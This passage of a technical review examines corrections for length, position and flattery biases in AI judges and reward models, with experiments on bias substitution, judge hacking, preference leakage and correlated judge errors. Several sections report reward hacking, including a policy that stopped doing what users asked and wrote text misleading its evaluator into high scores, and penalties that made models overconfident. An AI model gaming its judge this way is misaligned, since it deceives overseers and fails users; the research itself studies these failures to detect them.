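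Position bias is easier to estimate because verdicts in both orders are enough to identify it, as *BayesJudge* (2026) confirms. Flattery is harder to handle than position or length because no simple count can detect it. AI evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. To declare flattery as an attribute, a developer would first need a classifier to recognize it, and that classifier could be biased too.

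## What each correction leaves in the trained model

Developers usually test a correction on answers written before training, but the trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues use this difference to explain bias substitution, in which correcting one bias pushes the policy towards exploiting another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had described a similar problem in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), where suppressing one shortcut made the classifier rely more on others.

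### Old answers and the policy's own answers

A developer can measure how strongly a reward depends on length in a benchmark's answers, then subtract that effect. The corrected reward will show no dependence on length in those answers, because the developer calculated the correction from them. Training then moves the policy towards whichever answers earn the most corrected reward, and in the answers it moves towards, reward can depend on length differently.

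The choice of old answers used to fit the correction can determine whether it improves or worsens the policy's answers. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that fell with length among short answers and rose with length among longer ones. A straight-line correction added a bonus for length when fitted mostly to short answers, but a penalty when fitted to answers of average length. Because longer answers tended to be better in this simulation, the bonus raised the true quality of the policy's answers and the penalty lowered it.

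Tests on old answers still have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers it led to was 0.75 for best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of N answers, and 0.61 for PPO. Other reward models scored the answers, so the test wasn't fully independent.

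### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether the average level changed for any spurious feature other than the one the developer was correcting.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
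|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the benefit of correcting length bias outweighs the harm from a side effect such as extra confidence. This is easy to mistake for full success because the overall score improves. A separate category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which old answers the developer used, as in the simulation.

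The right-hand column counts any change in another spurious feature as "substitution", including a welcome decrease. If a length correction also reduced flattery but made answers slightly worse, it would count as harmful substitution in this table. A developer should therefore check whether each feature increased or decreased, as well as the label.

### What old answers cannot show

Their Theorem 3.9 proves that tests on old answers can't always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every old answer.

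The proof uses a small example that describes each answer by its length, confidence and quality, each measured relative to the average. True reward depends only on quality, but the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. The correction subtracts length and leaves confidence + quality. In the old answers, the three features are unrelated.

In the reference policy's own answers, they may be related. If the features follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the exact solution for the best policy gives two simple results. Removing the reward for length changes average confidence by −(correlation of length with confidence)/β, and it changes average quality by −(correlation of length with quality)/β. Here are four reference policies with β = 1:

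| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The old answers, the reward and the correction are identical in all four rows, so every test on the old answers gives the same result. The outcomes differ because a reward for length also encourages whatever tends to come with length in a particular policy's answers. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if that policy's long answers are usually its best ones, and raises quality if they are usually padded.

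Confidence falls in both rows where it changes. The example therefore proves that the tests can't distinguish the outcomes as defined, but it doesn't show pressure moving from length to confidence.

Old answers can still be informative without contradicting the theorem. If they come from the reference policy, a developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(reward/β). This works badly when the trained policy prefers answers that the reference policy rarely writes. At β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.62 higher than another's gets about 490 times the weight, so a few answers can determine the estimate.

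If a correction halves all the reward differences, the ranking of the answers stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. At β = 0.1, a real quality advantage of 0.5 multiplies the better answer's odds by about 148, and halving the advantage reduces this factor to about 12. A test that only checks which answer scores higher would miss this loss.

Answers from both trained policies, a measure of their true quality and a list of spurious features are enough to identify the outcome (Theorem 3.10), because the definitions of the outcomes use only averages over those answers. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of true quality, and a feature missing from the list can change unnoticed. A developer can therefore show at most that no substitution occurred among the features on the list.

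This positive result applies to any two policies, including ones trained on different pairs or with a different DPO loss. The proof of the negative result covers only corrections that act directly on a reward, explicit or implicit. Lamparth and colleagues expect the negative result to hold for changes to the data or the loss too, but don't prove it.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

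Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training by optimizing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. This reinforcement learning method samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each value.

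| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

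Confidence and factual accuracy did not change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. One plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, a 15-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.2 points, and the policy can avoid that loss by omitting the caveat. Lamparth and colleagues also note that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, which would further reward the policy for dropping caveats.

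Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the extra confidence doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The penalty may also have led the policy to leave out information or reasoning that helped it answer correctly, which would be overcorrection. This combination is classified as harmful substitution in the six-outcome table because both quality and another feature changed.

The experiment may also have penalized a bias that was already small, because the developers of this Skywork reward model had curated its training data to reduce length bias. Such curation can even reverse the bias. The researchers chose the penalty sizes without estimating how much the reward model favored length. The result is therefore strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence about whether a penalty of the right size would.

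A length penalty could also change other features that vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts by people who, according to Reddit users, had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could encourage this kind of flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy gave in to users.

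### Retesting published corrections

In the retest of Huang and colleagues' score-against-length curve described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues found that after correction, the four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. But on grade-school math problems, all five corrected models favored longer answers to the same problem, and in the four newer ones the correlation with length was stronger than before correction.

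The researchers also used the five reward models for best-of-N selection, with mixed effects on quality. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and rose for two others. On the math problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of these three losses were larger than the margin of error, but the researchers couldn't tell whether overcorrection or substitution caused them because they did not track other spurious features.

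The probe by Fein and colleagues did better, improving results for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the probe and the retest, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the test.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including the papers on R-DPO, the score-against-length curve and the probe. The evidence for the curve and the probe came from the retest. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained policy but did not measure the other spurious features on a stated list. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the policy's own answers.

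None of the 30 works had enough evidence to certify a success, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. The corrections may still have worked, and the standard is a demanding one for these works because most of them predate it. Ferrara and colleagues come closer to meeting it. In their comparison on MultiPref, they tracked Markdown as well as length and found that a strong length penalty increased the use of Markdown.

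### Comparing corrections at different stages

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of changes to the preference data, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues think the result of balancing lengths in the data is consistent with overcorrection. Harmful substitution is also possible, because the study did not measure other spurious features or try partial balancing. The study predates ODIN, R-DPO and most other corrections that developers would now consider.

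Later comparisons conflict on whether it works better to correct the data or the training objective. Bu and colleagues found that policies trained with ODIN did better than policies trained with length-balanced data, but Liu and colleagues got better win rates by adding off-topic pairs to the data than by using ODIN. Balancing lengths and adding off-topic pairs are very different changes to the data, so the particular method probably matters more than whether it changes the data or the objective. Both tests used a GPT-4 model as the evaluator.

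Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, compared their own method with two length corrections. (They are not the group that rewrote answers to create new pairs.) Their method, PFP, tries to stop a policy's preferences from narrowing over several rounds of training:

- GPT-4o reads 10,000 labeled pairs and infers which features decided each label, choosing one feature from each of five groups, such as style, tone and informativeness.
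- A classifier learns to predict these features from the prompt. PFP then adjusts its predictions so that each feature is as common in new prompts as in the original data.
- GPT-4o turns the chosen features into two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's prompt. The policy writes one answer under each.
- The policy's own implicit reward picks the winner, and the policy trains on the pair with DPO.

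Training started from a Mistral 7B model and ran for four rounds, with 5,000 new prompts in each. The comparison methods used iterative DPO, in which the policy also writes new answers every round, but a separate reward model, PairRM, labels them. One subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and the other used R-DPO's loss.

| Method | Characters before the four rounds | Characters afterwards | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
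|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,409 | 1,709 | 13.1% | 6.53 |
| With a length penalty | 1,409 | 1,689 | 12.2% | 6.60 |
| With R-DPO | 1,409 | 1,613 | 13.1% | 6.80 |
| PFP | 1,135 | 1,187 | 15.2% | 6.88 |

PFP's answers grew by only 52 characters, compared with 300 for ordinary iterative DPO. More than half of the final difference in length already existed before the four rounds, because PFP had used system prompts in its initial training too. The system prompts seem to affect length more than carefully matching features does. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, answers still averaged only 1,211 characters, although the win rate fell to 11.6%. Conciseness is one of the possible features, so some prompts probably asked directly for short answers.

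PFP also took its labels from its own implicit reward, while the others used PairRM. Its β was 0.1, compared with 0.01 for iterative DPO, and the smaller β may have made the other methods' answers longer. A policy trained with implicit-reward labels but without PFP's features averaged 2,412 characters, so the source of the labels does not explain PFP's short answers.

PFP also preserves whatever preferences are in the original data. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, although Kim and colleagues describe the preferences as human. PFP can stop GPT-4's biases from growing over repeated rounds, but it isn't designed to remove them.

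The two middle rows are the closest available comparison of a label-time correction with a training-time correction. In iterative DPO, the reward only decides which answer wins, so subtracting a length penalty from it changes the labels. R-DPO changes the loss instead. The penalty prevented about 7% of the growth in length and R-DPO about a third, but that may be because R-DPO's correction was larger. The policies also generated different answers after the first round, so they did not train on identical labels, and GPT-4 was the evaluator.

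None of these studies applies both kinds of correction to the same AI-judge labels and then measures the results with careful human ratings or checkable answers. So claims that correcting the labels is generally better than correcting the training objective, or the reverse, rest on comparisons between methods that also differ in other ways.

### Replacing one label signal with another

Correcting bias in the labels can also replace one problem with another. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions that undergraduates had written on a peer-learning platform. Ordinary preference labels tend to reward long, fluent explanations, so the researchers instead used an entailment score, which is a small model's estimate of how strongly an explanation implies the correct answer.

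Bao and colleagues report that training on entailment alone produced short passages that repeated the answer, while training on a language model's quality score alone made the passages verbose again. They therefore combined the two scores to choose the preference pairs. The combination raised entailment in 11 of 15 tests across three models and five subjects.

Their figures only partly support this account. For Qwen3-8B on one set of biology questions, the average entailment score was 0.196 before preference training and 0.142 after training on entailment alone. If the policy had learned to exploit the entailment score, the score should have risen. Training on the combined signal gave 0.182, higher than either signal alone but still below the starting point. Entailment was both a training signal and the main measure of success, so gains on it don't show that the explanations became more useful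 to students.

### How much a stronger judge helps

Correcting a known bias leaves the judge's other errors in place, and a policy can exploit those too. A better judge makes fewer such errors, but it is less clear whether the judge's own ability or its advantage over the policy matters more.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this on grade-school math problems. Wang used GRPO to train two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The judge's approval was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. By the end of training, judges accepted more of the policies' test answers in all 11 combinations of policy and judge where Wang recorded this, but test accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations tested. When a program checked the answers instead, the larger policy's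 accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned more from a reliable reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain with either kind of reward.

The next table gives the results for the smaller policy. The accuracy column gives the chance, before training, that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The last column shows how far the share of wrong answers the judge accepts moved from its initial value towards 100%. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, which is 37% of the way to accepting all of them.

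| Judge | Accuracy before training | How far the policy fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 85% |

The larger judge in each family was harder to fool, but size was a poor guide when comparing families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%. A developer would learn more from testing how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones than from its parameter count.

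A large advantage over the policy did not reliably protect the judge from being fooled. The smaller policy got halfway to fooling a judge 6.3 times its size after about 26 steps, while the larger policy took about 90 steps to get halfway with a stronger judge only 4.9 times its size. Across the 12 combinations, how far the policy fooled the judge had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy and −0.30 with its advantage over the policy. The difference between these correlations is too uncertain to show whether accuracy or advantage matters more.

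The experiment used small models on one task, with two to four runs per combination. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports having checked the figures. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies more capable than their judges. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues (2026), who studied that situation and found that weakening the judge made exploitation faster.

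The outcome of training depends on the starting policy as well as the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that, in GRPO experiments on math, the flaw exploited first was the one with the highest product of two rates, how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's average accuracy did not predict exploitation. This fits the theorem about old answers, in which the same reward and correction lead to different outcomes with different reference policies.

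### The corrections side by side

In the table below, M marks a result that at least one experiment measured, and I marks an inference from how the method works. A dash means there is neither a measurement nor a clear expectation. "Useful detail" means content that makes an answer longer and better.

The last column gives the change needed to undo each correction, and all its entries are inferences. After any of these changes, the developer must retrain the policy, usually from the reference policy, because restoring the old labels or loss does not alter an already trained policy.

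| Correction | Leftover bias | Overcorrection | Substitution | Information lost | Cost | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging both answer orders | Length bias stays (I) | Unlikely (I) | Unlikely (I) | None (I) | Two judge calls per pair (I) | Use one order |
| Telling the judge to ignore length | Nearly all (M) | Possible if the judge prefers short answers (I) | – | Little (I) | One sentence in the prompt (I) | Label again |
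| Score-against-length curve | Can remain or reverse within a prompt (M) | Possible: quality fell in some retests (M) | – | Useful detail (I) | Seconds of computing (M) | Restore the original scores |
| Correction from human labels | Biases that people share (I) | Likely with few labels (I) | Less likely, because it acts on every bias (I) | None on average (I) | Hundreds of human labels or more (I) | Remove the correction term |
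| Dropping pairs with a large length gap | Longer answers can still win more often (I) | Possible with a one-sided filter (I) | – | Pairs decided by content (I) | Almost none (I) | Restore the pairs |
| Adding rewritten or off-topic pairs | Much reduced (M) | Possible: some answers became much shorter (M) | Avoiding the rewriting model's style (I) | Some accuracy on reasoning (M) | Hundreds of thousands of extra pairs (M) | Remove the new pairs |
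| PFP | Little further lengthening (M) | – | Little drift in the tracked features (M) | – | GPT-4o infers features and writes prompts (M) | Remove the system prompts |
| Length penalty | Varies with the length gap (I) | Reversed the preference on MultiPref (M) | More confidence, more Markdown (M) | Factual accuracy (M) | Tuning the penalty (I) | Set the penalty to zero |
| Length normalization | Bias in the labels stays (I) | 15-token answers from SimPO (M) | – | Some tokens of longer answers count less (I) | Almost none (I) | Restore the standard loss |
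| Separate length component | ODIN still favored length (M) | Slight with FiMi-RM (M) | Possible (I) | Useful detail (I) | Training a reward model (I) | Add the length score back |
| Fitted bias parameter | About half the lengthening (M) | Likely if longer answers are better (I) | Undeclared biases stay (M) | Useful detail (I) | One extra number (I) | Fix the parameter at zero |

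## Measuring success when the evaluator shares the bias

Many of the win rates in earlier sections came from an AI evaluator, often a version of GPT-4. In a typical experiment, a judge labels the preference pairs, the developer corrects for the judge's bias, and a similar judge then decides whether the corrected policy is better. If the second judge has the same bias, it will count part of the correction's success as a loss of quality. JudgeLM's close agreement with GPT-4 was hard to interpret for a similar reason, because GPT-4 had supplied its training labels.

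### How a shared bias distorts a win rate

Suppose the evaluator favors longer answers by 0.62 in log-odds, like the 65-in-100 judge, and also favors answers with lists by 0.90. When quality is equal, it picks the version with a list about 71 times in 100, which is within the range Soumik measured for markdown. The evaluator compares two corrected policies with an uncorrected one whose answers are always longer. Policy A's answers are 0.30 better than the uncorrected policy's. Policy B's are 0.10 worse, but they always contain a list and the uncorrected policy's never do.

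| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference in quality | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Effect of the evaluator's length bias | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Effect of its list bias | 0 | +0.90 |
| Win rate from an unbiased evaluator | 57% | 48% |
| Win rate from this evaluator | 42% | 54% |
| The same, with the length effect removed | 57% | 69% |

A developer who trusts the raw win rate will reject the better policy and keep the worse one. A length-controlled win rate corrects the result for policy A, because only length distorted it. It makes the result for policy B less accurate, because the penalty for short answers had been offsetting most of the bonus for lists, and the adjustment removes only the penalty.

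A developer can add terms for lists, headings and bold type to the regression, which some benchmarks call "style control". But a regression can adjust only for features that someone has identified and can count.

### A policy that misled its evaluators

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a fixed "gold-standard judge" that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores, then used those judges to provide the reward for training three policies with GRPO. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's would reveal a policy exploiting the training judge.

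The smaller judges were either ordinary judges, which gave a score immediately, or reasoning judges, which wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

Policies trained with ordinary judges soon earned almost the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on fixed answers didn't predict the collapse. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge given the gold-standard judge's grading criteria scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet only the policies trained with the ordinary judge collapsed.

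Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. When the researchers inspected 100 examples from the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked and was consistently writing text that misled the evaluator into giving high scores. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the behavior, but the judge still gave it high scores.

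The policy also scored high on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, even with style control. Without style control, it won more than 95% of comparisons.

OpenAI made both evaluators, which makes the transfer to GPT-4.1 less surprising. The two Qwen policies also did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, policies trained with those judges received inflated scores only from the training judge. This suggests that an evaluator is least reliable when the training judge has learned to reason the same way.

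### Preference leakage between related models

An evaluator can also favor a policy because of where the policy's training data came from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a student model on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how far the related judge's win rate for a student exceeds the average of both judges' rates for that student, as a share of that average. The result is then averaged over the two students. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the average win rate is 50%, that means about 62% from the related judge and 38% from the other. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges choose similar answers.

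In these tests, the students imitated the large models' answers. When the large models instead only labeled pairs and the students trained with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%, or about 53% compared with 47%. That is much smaller, but a 5-point difference is as large as many of the gains papers report for their corrections. Leakage from imitation was also lower when the evaluator was less closely related to the model that generated the data. It was 8.9% when the evaluator was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when it came from another series by the same company.

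Li and colleagues asked judges to recognize answers from their own student models, and the judges performed close to chance. A small classifier trained on those answers identified the right student 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carry a recognizable style, but a developer can't detect leakage by asking the judge to recognize them.

Judges can favor their own family even when no training data links them to the model they evaluate. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, none of which was shown its own answers. It compared how much support each family's answers got from the same-family judge and from the other three. The same-family judge gave 6.7 percentage points more support on average, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for length, similarity of style and human verdicts barely changed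 this difference. In the top ten of one length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking, eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models were smaller than 6.7 points.

Holding the answers' family fixed matters because the more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, correlated at 0.95 with the families' quality. That comparison made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, although their corrected figures are both 7.6 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality, and reports that GPT and Claude judges favor their own families but finds no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges.

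### Judges from unrelated families

Using an evaluator from another family should reduce family preference and preference leakage. If a corrected policy wins only according to evaluators related to its training judge, the developer has good reason to doubt the gain. Even a win according to unrelated evaluators is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

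*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When one model graded the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

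Newer judges show the same pattern. The authors of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons. All three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges with equally precise average results is

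n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Frontier judges from different providers shared about as much error as Gemini models did with each other. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open one were nearly uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was still slightly more accurate than one of the mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

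AI judges can all agree and still be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine judges from seven model families classify how pairs of sentences relate. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study counts errors of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the shared error comes from length or format. A developer can measure that part separately with pairs of responses edited to differ only in those features.

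### Tests without an AI evaluator

Blind human comparison at matched length gives the most direct evidence about open-ended answers. Annotators see one answer from each policy in random order, without knowing which policy produced which. To match lengths, the developer can sample several answers per prompt from each policy and pair two whose lengths differ by less than 10%, so that length can't explain the result.

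Matching answers by length also hides any harm from shortening them. If the corrected policy usually leaves out a step that users need, the matched pairs will tend to include only its fuller answers. Annotators therefore also need to compare answers chosen without regard to length and check whether the extra text in the longer one is useful.

Human verdicts are noisy, and people may also favor lists. Awuni and colleagues had three NLP researchers label 400 pairs and excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict, counting ties, on only 66.5% of pairs.

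When tasks have checkable answers, a program can compare each answer with a known solution, which avoids questions of taste. These tasks show whether a correction damaged knowledge or reasoning, but not whether it improved essays or advice. Free-form questions are more informative than multiple choice, where scores did not drop under the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested.

An average over benchmarks may also include an AI evaluator's verdicts. In one test by Geng and colleagues, DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average over eight benchmarks by 1.2 points. One of the eight was AlpacaEval, which an AI evaluator scores, and without it the gain is about 0.8 points.

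### Changing or removing the attribute

Pairs of answers edited to differ only in length or format can test the evaluator as well as the labeling judge. With 400 pairs in which one answer is padded, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a 65% preference for the padded answer is easy to distinguish from 50%. The same pairs can show which answers a policy's implicit reward scores higher, as the held-out gap does for ordinary pairs. This test covers only the attributes that the developer edits.

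Some attributes can be measured without an evaluator. Ferrara and colleagues read the rate of their planted names directly from the policy's probabilities, and average length and the share of answers with lists are just as easy to measure. These measurements show how the policy changed, but not whether the change helped users.

Another option is to remove the attribute before an AI evaluator scores the answers. A program can strip markdown exactly, but a second model has to rewrite the text to change its length or tone. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to neutralize the style of answers, which reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting reduced it to 9.8%, so about half the leakage remained with either method.

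Their other results for rewriting are less encouraging. On human-labeled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its own answers more often than it wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points without correction, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 7.3 after an adjustment based on separate labeled data. Stripping formatting also hides cases where a list made the answer easier to use.

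### Correcting the evaluator with human labels

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare two ways to correct an AI evaluator's win rate with human labels. One is prediction-powered inference, the subtraction behind DDPO. The other, the Rogan-Gladen method, calculates the human win rate θ from the evaluator's win rate p:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

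Here q₁ is how often the evaluator picks the corrected policy's answer when people do, and q₀ is how often it rejects that answer when people do. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen approach and notes that most published evaluations give no confidence interval.

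Neither correction transfers safely to a new policy. In the earlier example, suppose unbiased people agree with the evaluator on 80% of the comparisons for policy A. The evaluator's win rate is then 15 points too low, with q₁ = 69% and q₀ = 95%. Policy B has a measured win rate of 54% and a true win rate of 48%. Applying policy A's figures to policy B gives 70% by subtraction and 77% by the formula. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model separately.

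Each new policy therefore needs its own human labels, and once those are collected, the AI evaluator adds little precision. For policy A, 1,000 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.56 points. Combining them with 5,000 AI verdicts by plain subtraction reduces it only to 1.50 points.

### A test plan for one length correction

Suppose a developer wants to compare one length correction with ordinary DPO, using the same judge's labels for both. Tests on old answers can't prove that the correction works, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend training from at least two reference policies. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) alongside correctness. The plan below also tracks formatting and includes human comparisons. It trains both versions three times from each of two reference policies, for a total of 12 runs.

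The developer sets the limits before training. The sample sizes are for one reference policy, with answers drawn equally from its three runs. Changes are relative to ordinary DPO unless the table gives a different baseline.

| Measure | Sample | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answers to 2,000 new prompts | More than half of DPO's lengthening remains, or answers are over 10% shorter than the reference policy's |
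| Human preference, ordinary answers | 1,000 blind comparisons | Win rate below 48.1% |
| Human preference, matched length | 1,000 blind comparisons | Win rate below 48.1% |
| Accuracy | 2,000 free-form questions with known answers | Falls by more than 3 points |
| Confidence | Stated confidence, from 0 to 1, on the same questions | Rises by more than 0.03 with no gain in accuracy, or separates right from wrong answers less well by more than 0.03 |
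| Sycophancy | 1,000 questions that both policies answer correctly, repeated with the user suggesting a wrong answer | Gives in more often by over 5 points |
| Format | Lists, headings and bold type in the 2,000 answers | Share of answers with any of them rises by more than 5 points |

The 48.1% limit is based on the judgment that a true win rate of 45% would be an unacceptable loss. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 points, and an observed rate of 48.1% puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 45%. A correction that leaves quality unchanged passes each comparison about 88% of the time. The other limits are also matters of judgment, mostly two to three standard errors, so sampling error alone should seldom cause a failure. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so if the direction of a change differs among the three runs, the developer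 needs more runs.

Human comparison is likely to take the most labor after training. At three minutes each, the 4,000 comparisons for two reference policies take 200 hours. Having an AI evaluator from an unrelated family judge the same pairs adds little work and shows how far its verdicts differ from people's. The evaluator should see each pair in both orders, since even MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

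If people prefer the corrected policy's answers only when they are compared with answers of the same length, the correction has probably removed useful detail. If answers get shorter but confidence, sycophancy or formatting rises past its limit, the correction has moved the policy towards another bias, even if people still prefer its answers.

Policy A would almost certainly pass the comparison of ordinary answers, even though the biased evaluator gives it a win rate of only 42%. Policy B, with a true win rate just below 48%, would pass that comparison about one time in three, but it would still fail the format test because all of its answers contain lists.
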